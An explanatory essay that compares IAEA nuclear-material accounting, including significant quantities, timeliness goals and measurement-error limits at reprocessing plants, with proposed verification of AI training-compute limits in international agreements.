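# Significant quantities and protracted versus abrupt diversion in compute accounting

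## Nuclear safeguards, AI training compute and the common accounting problem

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its benchmark is the significant quantity (SQ), which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out (IAEA, 2022). For plutonium, this is 8 kg. Diversion means taking safeguarded material out of declared use for a prohibited or unknown purpose. A state can divert a significant quantity all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts that add up to one over an accounting period (protracted diversion). Protracted diversion is harder to detect because measurements in a working plant always carry some error, and a small enough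 loss is hard to tell from that error.

Proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence face much the same problem. Several would ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power ("compute"), or require states to declare such training. Such an agreement needs its own significant quantity, an amount of compute that inspectors must not miss. A violator could again divert that amount all at once, in one large secret training run, or gather it in pieces from many places over a long time.

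### What the IAEA verifies

The legal basis for most safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every party without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers all source and special fissionable material (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory or under its control, whether or not the state has declared the material. Ore still in mines and mills is exempt.

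Japan Atomic Energy Agency figures for 2024 add up to 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. In mid-2025, the IAEA listed 191 states with safeguards agreements of any type. These include the five nuclear-weapon states that are party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which volunteer selected facilities, and a few states outside the treaty, whose agreements cover only specified items. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency made nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

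The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) is the template for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Its paragraph 28 sets the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons or to purposes unknown, and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection. The objective is limited to "significant quantities", so small losses may escape notice. What counts as "timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. The agency does not have to find a bomb, because material that has left peaceful use for "purposes unknown" already counts as diverted.

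Nuclear safeguards rely mainly on bookkeeping. A plant's operator and the state record how much nuclear material comes in, goes out and is on hand, and the IAEA checks those accounts with its own measurements and observations. Cameras and seals support the accounts. Under INFCIRC/153, the technical result for each accounting area is a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF), with its limits of accuracy. MUF is the difference between the amount recorded in the books and the amount a physical inventory finds. Someone then has to interpret that figure in light of its uncertainty.

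The states that negotiated this template also wanted it to limit the burden of safeguards. Safeguards must not hamper economic development or interfere unduly with plant operations, and the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. AI companies and governments would surely ask for at least as much protection.

Accounts can only catch cheating with material that has at some point entered the accounts. For that reason the IAEA glossary separates three objectives for states with comprehensive agreements:

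- to detect diversion of declared material at declared facilities;
- to detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities;
- to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

A declared facility is one that the state has reported to the IAEA, and an undeclared facility is one that it had a duty to report but did not. The agency's work used to centre on declared sites. After undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency began in 1993 to strengthen its ability to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. That effort led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the agency further legal authority in states that accept it.

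### Items and bulk material

The difficulty of accounting for nuclear material depends on its physical form. Some of it comes as identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, rods, plates and sealed drums, so the correct count is a whole number. At most reactors and fuel stores, where the items stay intact, inspectors count them, read their identification, test some with instruments that don't damage them, and confirm that nobody has opened or swapped any.

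Bulk material is loose, in the form of solutions, gases, powders, or small units, such as fuel pellets, so numerous that nobody identifies each one. Nuclear material is normally in bulk form at plants that convert or enrich uranium, fabricate fuel, or reprocess spent fuel to separate plutonium. Inspectors there rely on measurements of weight, volume and concentration, each with an uncertainty. Some material also stays in pipes, filters and equipment after the plant shuts down. Operators mostly estimate this "hold-up" from models, with larger uncertainties than ordinary accounting measurements. Two measurements of the same plant will therefore differ slightly even when both are honest. While a missing fuel assembly needs an explanation, a few missing grams of plutonium in solution may reflect only measurement or estimation error.

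### Training compute and the chip-year

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting them repeatedly. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question. Most chips that run models can also train them, as noted in the *Summary* of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Inspectors therefore can't tell just from finding a hall full of chips whether it is used for training or inference, just as they can't tell from the presence of an enrichment plant how its product will be used.

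The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Capacity* is the number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that a chip or cluster can perform. A cluster is a group of chips wired together so that they can work on one job. Training compute relates to capacity as distance does to speed, but the units are easy to confuse because their names differ by only a letter or a slash.

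Training compute is worth counting because it is, as MIRI puts it, a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is also the easiest input to count. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that chips are physical, occupy conspicuous buildings, and come from very few manufacturers, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

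To move between a number of FLOP and a number of chips one needs a conversion, and the usual reference chip is the H100 from the American company Nvidia. The manufacturer's specification from NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s) for the chip in BFLOAT16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains the asterisk: the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, and without the shortcut the value halves. That leaves about 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s at peak. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume that they reach 40% of it. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so one H100 in one year performs

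990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3.16 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP.

This amount is one chip-year. Dividing a training run's total compute by it gives the number of H100s that would finish the run in a year, and finishing the same run in less time takes proportionally more chips.

| Training compute | Chip-years | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 80 | about 290 |
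| 10^25 FLOP | about 800 | about 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 | about 29,000 |

The 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic are both assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, bases its cost estimates on 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. With those assumptions, a chip-year would be about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and 32 chips instead of 80 would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Chip-year figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough for most of what follows, where the amounts in dispute differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

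Other chips count as H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips are therefore about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses 8-bit operations where the chip supports them, so for some chips it will not exactly match a 16-bit comparison.

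In mid-2026 the largest training run with a public estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 40,000 chip-years. The largest known AI data centre at the time had a capacity of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and could, on paper, perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock in January 2026 was above 15 million H100-equivalents, so looking for eighty chips would mean looking for about five in every million.

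### What an AI compute agreement would look like

In its basic form, the agreement sets an amount of training compute and attaches a rule to it, which may be a ban or a duty to declare. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for runs above a lower threshold, and prohibiting anyone from keeping more than a handful of chips together outside monitored facilities. In the scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would check for that notice before granting access to large amounts of computing power.

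Verification of AI compute divides into the same two tasks as nuclear safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as confirming that declared uses of compute were what their owners said they were and that they comply with the rules. The second is confirming that no large undeclared uses exist, which requires accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a scattered collection of chips big enough to break the rules. In AI, a declared facility is a data centre that its owner has reported to the verifiers. A prohibited run can take place in an undeclared facility, or in a declared one under a false description.

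Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. That scope fits a limit of around 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. But 80 H100s running for a year would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a check designed for thousands of chips could miss them.

Compute differs from nuclear material in one way that matters for accounting. Chips can be counted like fuel assemblies, while their computing time is more like a liquid, which a cheat can divert in any amount. But plutonium taken from a store is missing afterwards, whereas a chip that has spent a month on a prohibited job is still in its rack when the inspector comes to count. Someone therefore has to check how the chip was used as well as whether it is there. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues on this ground for audited reports of how AI companies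 use their compute, since a developer can get round nearly any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

As of early December 2026, no treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their proposed treaty did not yet exist. Interest has grown since. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' upcoming meeting. But *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) still explored verification between the two countries as a possibility.

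The drafters of such a treaty will have to decide how much compute matters. The threshold for plutonium can be based on the amount needed for a bomb, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set their limits low. The drafters will also have to consider what happens if someone diverts the threshold amount in small pieces. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that robust auditing could hold the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6%, even against determined cheating. For a company that runs 100,000 H100s for a year, 6% is 6,000 chip-years, or about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector might be unable to tell a loss of that size from honest error.

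## How the nuclear significant quantity is set and used

In 1977 the IAEA set the quantities of nuclear material that its inspectors must not miss, and it still uses them. It pairs them with time limits because inspectors also need to know how often to visit. Critics have long argued that the quantities are too large, and they have a good case on the physics. The reasons for keeping them have more to do with how inspectors use them and what smaller quantities would cost.

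### The definition and the values

The IAEA glossary of 2022 adds two qualifications to its definition of the SQ as the approximate amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. The amount allows for the material that a state will unavoidably lose while converting it and manufacturing parts from it. And it is not a critical mass. The current values are:

| Material | Significant quantity | Category |
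|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct use |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) | Indirect use |
| Thorium | 20 t | Indirect use |

Indirect-use material needs further enrichment or time in a reactor before it could go into a bomb, while direct-use material needs neither. Enrichment plants concentrate uranium-235, an isotope, or variety, that makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium.

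For enriched uranium, the SQ is based only on uranium-235 content. One SQ is therefore about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 125 kg enriched to 20%. Just below 20%, the threshold triples to 75 kg of uranium-235, so the IAEA counts about 375 kg of uranium as one SQ. Cochran (2005) calculates in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that further enrichment would turn 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20% into 79 to 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or about three SQs.

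A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it depends heavily on enrichment. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) put it at about 400 kg for uranium enriched to 20% and 28 kg for uranium enriched to 90%, both surrounded by a layer that reflects neutrons back into the material. One SQ of 20% enriched uranium is 125 kg, less than a third of a critical mass. The IAEA's threshold is therefore strict for that material, unless the state can enrich it further. The SQ is a more practical measure than the critical mass because it estimates how much material a bomb-maker would have to take out of peaceful use, including whatever ends up as scrap and residue.

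### Where the numbers came from

An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s traces the values to a report that the UN Secretary-General sent to the General Assembly in October 1967. Twelve experts, each from a different country, wrote the report. The Assembly had asked about the effects of nuclear weapons and what acquiring them would mean for a country's security and economy, not about safeguards.

The figures appear in an annex on the cost of warheads, because the experts needed to know how much material goes into a warhead to estimate its cost. The United Nations' *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) gives about 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kg of plutonium for an explosion of around 20 kilotons (equal to 20,000 tons of TNT), about the size of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. It cites a Swedish study, made for the report, for both figures. The annex gives no costs for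 uranium-233 because nobody was known to have used it in a weapon, so the 8 kg figure for that material probably came from somewhere else.

Ten years later the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, had to quantify the phrase "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". According to Cochran, the group worked on the problem for several years before sending its estimates to the agency in 1977. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

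The booklet acknowledges that nobody can deduce such parameters from physical or technical axioms, and that policy influenced the choice. The original amounts referred to nearly pure bomb material, with more than 95% plutonium-239 or more than 90 to 95% uranium-235. The IAEA chose to keep the weights but apply them to almost all plutonium and to all uranium enriched to 20% or more, so each weight now covers materials that a weapon designer would regard as very different.

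The size of the allowance for losses is less clear. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation with a nuclear programme, tried to reconstruct it. Its *Technical Realities Confronting Transition to a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* notes that adding 30% to the 6.2 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb gives about 8 kg. The UN annex gives only the total, so it doesn't confirm the 30% figure.

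### Conversion time and how often inspectors visit

The time limits are based on the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built the conversion plants, tested the processes, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the bomb.

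Inspectors should discover a diversion within roughly the same time, so the IAEA sets timeliness goals that determine how often they check each kind of material. The goals below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) and apply to states where the agency has not concluded that undeclared nuclear material and activities are absent.

| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
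|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds such as oxides, or in unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The time allowed for detecting diversion is longer for irradiated fuel because a state would first have to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive waste. It is longest for low-enriched uranium because the uranium would have to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor.

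Cochran checked the shortest conversion time, estimated at 7 to 10 days, against the dates in 1945 when enriched uranium left the plant at Oak Ridge and finished parts left Los Alamos. He concluded that the laboratory had made the last components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so the estimate looks reasonable. But he found it puzzling that the detection goal for the same material is a month, by which time a well-prepared state could have finished the conversion. Even a ten-day goal would not satisfy him, because it would hardly give IAEA staff time to write their report or diplomats time to stop a weapons programme.

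The 1980s booklet partly explains the gap. Its guideline is only that detection time be of the same order of magnitude as conversion time, defined as within a factor of three, so a conversion time of ten days allows a detection time of about a month. The IAEA was then aiming for a detection time of two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so the goal has since loosened.

Plant operation also limits how often a full physical inventory can be taken. The operator has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert the material into a form that can be measured accurately. This often takes longer than the 7 to 10 days in question, so a plant that took inventory at that interval would never produce anything. The booklet puts the practical maximum at four full inventories a year, and most operators would accept only one or two. Between inventories, inspectors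 rely on cameras and seals for material that stays in place, and on frequent partial inventories for material that moves through the plant.

NRDC recounts that Iraq moved some 26 kg of its highly enriched uranium fuel, close to one SQ, between two IAEA inspections without telling the agency. Inspectors had checked the fuel in November 1990 and planned to return in April 1991. The move was part of a crash weapons programme that Iraq had ordered in August 1990. When war broke out in January 1991, the agency had not discovered the move or the programme.

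### The quantity component and the timeliness component

The IAEA's inspection goal for each facility combines the quantity and the time limit. The quantity component covers the checks the agency needs to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more over a material balance period (the interval between two full inventories) and that the facility did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. The timeliness component covers the periodic checks the agency needs to conclude that nobody abruptly diverted one SQ or more during the calendar year.

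Suppose someone removes 0.7 kg of plutonium every month from a plant that closes its material balance once a year. No monthly check would show a loss close to 8 kg, but the total reaches 8.4 kg by the end of the year. The timeliness component would miss this diversion, and only the annual balance might reveal it. If someone instead takes 8 kg on a single day in February, the annual balance should show the loss, but by then a bomb made from it could be ten months old. Interim inspections are meant to catch this kind of abrupt diversion sooner. The IAEA may also treat a smaller theft as abrupt if it removes a large fraction of the material the facility has declared.

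Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that the balance period is a year in most cases and that the agency in practice gives more weight to the quantity component. The booklet gives a reason to think slow diversion is more likely than abrupt diversion. A state that took several SQs at once would know that the next inventory would expose it, and it could instead legally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. A state that took a little at a time might hope to build up a secret stockpile over several years at low risk, although the booklet describes even this as unlikely. According to the booklet, slow diversion also makes quick detection less urgent, because the diverter needs a long time to collect one SQ. Once the diverter has the full SQ, however, it can be converted as quickly as material taken all at once.

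For material stored as separate items, the SQ also determines how many of them inspectors test. Take a store with 1,000 sealed cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants one SQ has to empty eight of them and fill them with something else. Inspectors pick cans at random, and assume that their instruments always recognise an emptied can. If P is the detection probability they want and d is the number of emptied cans, the share of cans they have to test is approximately

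1 − (1 − P)^(1/d).

For d = 8 and P = 90%, which the 2001 glossary calls the "high" level, the share of cans to test is 25%, or about 250. A larger SQ would mean testing fewer cans.

The goal for a particular facility can be smaller or larger than one SQ. Inspectors who count fuel assemblies at a research reactor aim to detect a single missing assembly, which normally contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. According to the booklet, a few plants handling large amounts of low-enriched uranium had goals of up to five SQs because measurements there were not accurate enough for a stricter goal.

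### The argument over lower values

The best-known attack on the values is NRDC's *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), which called them technically indefensible and proposed cutting them about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with half as much would still have yielded about 1 kiloton, enough to kill tens of thousands of people in a city. They also cited a 1951 American test series in which a device with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium reached about that yield. The US government allows its weapon experts to acknowledge that 4 kg is enough for a weapon.

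NRDC also objected to the allowance for losses. Losing 30% would mean wasting the outer 0.4 cm of a core with a radius of 4.5 cm, which seems like too much waste with modern machine tools. A state could also recover much of the scrap. Cochran and Paine would set the threshold below the amount needed for one bomb in any case, because a state can take material from more than one place.

In a footnote, the IAEA's booklet had conceded that the nuclear-weapon states could make bombs with much less material by using highly sophisticated techniques, but it regarded these as special cases. This defence has become less convincing over time. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known the techniques by the early 1950s, that the key information had since reached the open literature, and that safeguards also apply to countries as technically advanced as Japan and Germany.

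A better defence is that the SQ is a planning unit for inspections and was never meant as the least material a bomb needs. Moore (2025) complains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that writers often present it as that minimum. An inspection designed to detect the loss of 8 kg will still detect smaller losses some of the time. In the store with 1,000 cans, a sample of 250 has a 90% chance of including at least one of eight emptied cans. If the thief has emptied only four, the chance is about 68%. For a single can it is 25%, a risk that a thief who needed just 1 kg might well accept.

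The planning defence therefore explains how a figure of 8 kg can be useful, but it doesn't show that 8 kg is the right figure. If 4 kg is enough for a bomb, the IAEA's assurance about one bomb's worth is weaker than its nominal detection probability suggests. Moore accepts this, and writes of an arguable "hole" in the system that states should recognise and keep under review. The glossary's wording can also mislead, because a reader who learns that a bomb "cannot be excluded" at 8 kg will naturally assume that it can be excluded at 5 kg.

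### What lower values would cost

The IAEA did not change its plutonium threshold, though it does not seem to have disputed the physics very hard. Cochran and Paine attached to their report a Wall Street Journal article from August 1994, in whose headline the agency itself called the threshold too high.

Moore argues that money and politics keep the IAEA from lowering its significant quantities (SQs). If it halved the SQ for plutonium to 4 kg, the figure he gives for the US Department of Energy, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of funds, so any change in the values becomes politically charged among its member states.

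Doubling is only a rule of thumb. It makes sense for a thief who removes material at a steady rate and would collect half the amount in half the time. But the timeliness goals depend on the form of the material, so halving the SQ would not change them. Much of the extra work would come during each visit. In the store with 1,000 cans, inspectors would have to test about 440 cans instead of 250 to keep the same 90% chance of detection. With Cochran and Paine's SQ of 1 kg, they would have to test 900. They would also have to visit more places, because a laboratory with 2 kg of plutonium would have two SQs instead of a quarter of one.

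Plants that handle loose material would have a harder time, and some large ones already struggle to account for 8 kg. Cochran and Paine imagine a small fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium settles in the equipment each year and operators can measure this residue only to within about 10%. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year and takes about five years to approach 8 kg. With an SQ of 1 kg, it would exceed the threshold within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the operator to shut the plant and clean it out. Cochran and Paine see this as an argument for the lower value, because in those extra four years someone could hide the theft of several bombs' worth of plutonium in the uncertainty. For the operator, however, the plant would be closed much more of the time.

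A lower SQ would thus have forced the IAEA either to find much more money or to admit that it was missing its own goals at more facilities. It's not surprising that the provisional figures of 1977 became permanent. The agency has been more willing to change where and how strictly it applies them. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a paper for an American nonproliferation group, found that the detection goals were unchanged after about fifteen years but no longer universally applied.

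### From facilities to whole states

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote down its Safeguards Criteria, which specify what inspectors check at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. The criteria rest on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, so a plutonium store would get the same treatment in a country with a large nuclear industry as in one with hardly any.

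Since the early 2000s the agency has been moving to plans for individual states. For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency's analysts first map the plausible acquisition paths, which are sequences of steps by which the state could obtain one SQ of weapon-usable material in metal form. For example, the state might divert spent fuel from a declared reactor, separate the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and make the metal at a secret site. The analysts then set detection targets for steps along the path, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain time. They also consider the state's technical capabilities and how well it cooperates, but they do not judge its intentions when analysing the paths.

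The SQ is still 8 kg of plutonium, but it now also marks the end of a path that may run through several facilities, some of them undeclared. In the 2001 glossary, detection time was the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, which roughly matched the conversion time. In the 2022 edition, it is the time available to detect a step on the path, for instance the time from the diversion to the end of the path. Inspectors have more time, and more chances to notice something, if a state would first have to build a separation plant than if it already has one.

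This flexibility lets the IAEA accept longer detection times and reduce its checks at certain facilities in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The case for fewer checks depends on that conclusion being right, and hidden plants are the hardest thing for the agency to rule out.

Outsiders also find it harder to judge how well the system works. According to a commentary from the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA's guidelines for such states still require inspectors to meet minimum quantity and timeliness goals, both at each facility and for the state as a whole. But the agency's annual safeguards report no longer shows whether inspectors met these goals, and since 2010 it has not included how well the agency verified direct-use material.

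## Why measurement error hides losses in a large plant

At a plant that handles loose nuclear material, inspectors must judge whether the material unaccounted for (MUF) is too large for measurement error to explain. They can do this fairly well in a small plant. But a large reprocessing plant separates several tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1% of that is enough for nine or ten bombs.

### One material balance

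The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. It then works out the MUF for each material balance period. In words, the equation in the IAEA glossary is

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

Receipts here cover every increase, and shipments every decrease, including waste and losses to radioactive decay.

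Imagine a plant that starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg in spent fuel, and sends out 980 kg as product and 5 kg in waste. According to the books, 65 kg should remain. The operator stops the plant and measures 62 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain. It should be exactly zero for sealed items, as for a count of chips. With loose material, the equation gives the same 3 kg whether the operator overestimated what came in, the material is stuck in a pipe, or somebody took it.

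The MUF also depends on the operator's figures, which a dishonest operator could falsify, so the IAEA takes its own measurements.

### Random and systematic error

Operators measure the plutonium in spent fuel indirectly because they can't weigh it. They dissolve the fuel, calculate the volume of the solution from the pressure in a tank, and have a laboratory measure the plutonium concentration in a sample. Each step adds some error.

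Random error varies from one measurement to the next and is sometimes high and sometimes low. Systematic error stays the same over a whole series of measurements, for instance because someone calibrated the tank wrongly. Suppose that 1,000 kg of plutonium arrives in 100 batches of 10 kg, and that each measurement has a random error of 1%, or 0.1 kg. The highs and lows partly cancel, so the error on the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches:

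0.1 kg × √100 = 1 kg, or 0.1% of the total.

Now suppose instead that the tank always reads 1% too high. Every batch adds another 0.1 kg in the same direction:

0.1 kg × 100 = 10 kg, or 1% of the total.

Measuring each batch four times would halve the random error but leave the systematic error at 10 kg. Laboratories can reduce systematic error by measuring standards of known content and correcting their results accordingly, but some unknown bias remains.

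*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes such an error at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan. The plant makes its first accurate measurement of plutonium in an input tank, where instruments read the pressure of air bubbling through tubes. During commissioning, sheaths around the tubes trapped the air and caused incorrect readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. If nobody had noticed the error, taking more readings would not have reduced it.

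Statisticians combine the errors in all four terms of the balance into one standard deviation, σMUF, which is roughly the typical size of the MUF when nothing is missing. If the four errors are independent, σMUF is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a plant with a small stock and a large flow, the errors on receipts and shipments contribute most of σMUF. When those errors are mostly systematic, σMUF grows in proportion to the flow. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. It expects 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores.

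### How large a loss has to be

Here σ means σMUF, and we assume that the MUF follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Its average is zero if nothing is missing and L if someone has removed an amount L. The spread is the same in both cases.

Inspectors need a threshold above which they raise an alarm. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm rate of 5%. To detect the loss with 95% probability, the MUF must exceed that threshold in 95% of cases when L is missing. By symmetry, this happens when L lies another 1.645σ above the threshold:

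L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

Smaller losses can still raise an alarm, with a probability of 50% for a loss of 1.645σ and 26% for a loss of 1σ. Lowering the false alarm rate makes losses harder to detect. At a rate of 1%, the example given in the IAEA glossary, a loss would have to reach 3.97σ to have a 95% chance of raising an alarm.

The rule also assumes that inspectors know σ. Ehinger and Johnson found that a major problem at Tokai, Japan's older reprocessing site, was that the operator did not provide reliable uncertainties. An operator that overstates its measurement errors raises the alarm threshold, so it can divert more material without triggering the alarm. This is one reason the IAEA checks the operator's measurement quality against international target values.

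### Miller's estimate for Rokkasho

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the rule to Japan's planned Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. According to the NPEC paper, he assumed an uncertainty of 1% and one physical inventory a year, and found that a loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 SQs, to meet the 95% standard.

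The estimate implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg, a σ of 75 kg and an alarm threshold of about 123 kg. One SQ, which is 8 kg, is about 0.1% of the throughput, or a tenth of σ. If someone stole that much, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5%, the false-alarm rate, to about 6%.

The table below applies the same 1% to two smaller plants, using capacities from Ehinger and Johnson. It assumes that spent fuel is about 1% plutonium and that each plant runs at full capacity and takes one inventory a year.

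| Plant | Plutonium per year | σ | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting one SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany (1971–1990) | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg (1.2 SQ) | 85% |
| Tokai, Japan | 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg (4 SQ) | 20% |
| Rokkasho, Japan | 7,500 kg | 75 kg | 246 kg (31 SQ) | 6% |

The measurements are equally good in all three rows, but the error grows with the size of the plant while the SQ stays at 8 kg. The operator at Rokkasho would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 0.03% to detect the loss of one SQ with 95% probability.

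The IAEA knew about this problem. For a time it used 3.29σ to set a relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements at a particular plant could detect. The agency's 1991 criteria did not include the term. Some saw this as a tightening of standards, but the NPEC paper suggests that it could also have been a way to conceal how poorly conventional accounting performs.

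Another option is to accept more false alarms. The IAEA's advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false alarm rate below 5%. The NPEC paper argues that this standard is too lax since the attacks of September 2001, noting that the public now accepts far more sensitive screening at airports. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) warns that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. The dispute hardly matters for a single SQ at Rokkasho, because even with a false alarm rate of 20%, the annual balance would detect the theft of 8 kg only about 23% of the time.

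### What has improved since 1990

Miller named three improvements that could change the conclusion: more accurate measurements in the chemical process, more frequent balances, and better measurements of plutonium in waste.

The NPEC paper noted in 2005 that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1%, and took this as perhaps the best sign that little had changed. The 2022 glossary still gives 1%, but it explains that its values date from the 1970s, so they would be the same even if plants had improved. Better evidence comes from Shirley Johnson, a former head of the IAEA's Rokkasho safeguards project and co-author of the Oak Ridge study of the plant. According to Kuperman and colleagues, Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that the system could not come close to detecting one SQ even with an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8%. In Miller's calculation, that uncertainty would lower the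 detectable loss from 246 kg to between 170 and 200 kg.

More frequent balances help more in theory. Only about 144 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a week, and 3.29 times 1% of that is less than 5 kg. Miller therefore found that weekly inventories would be enough to detect the abrupt loss of one SQ. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so it can't be done weekly.

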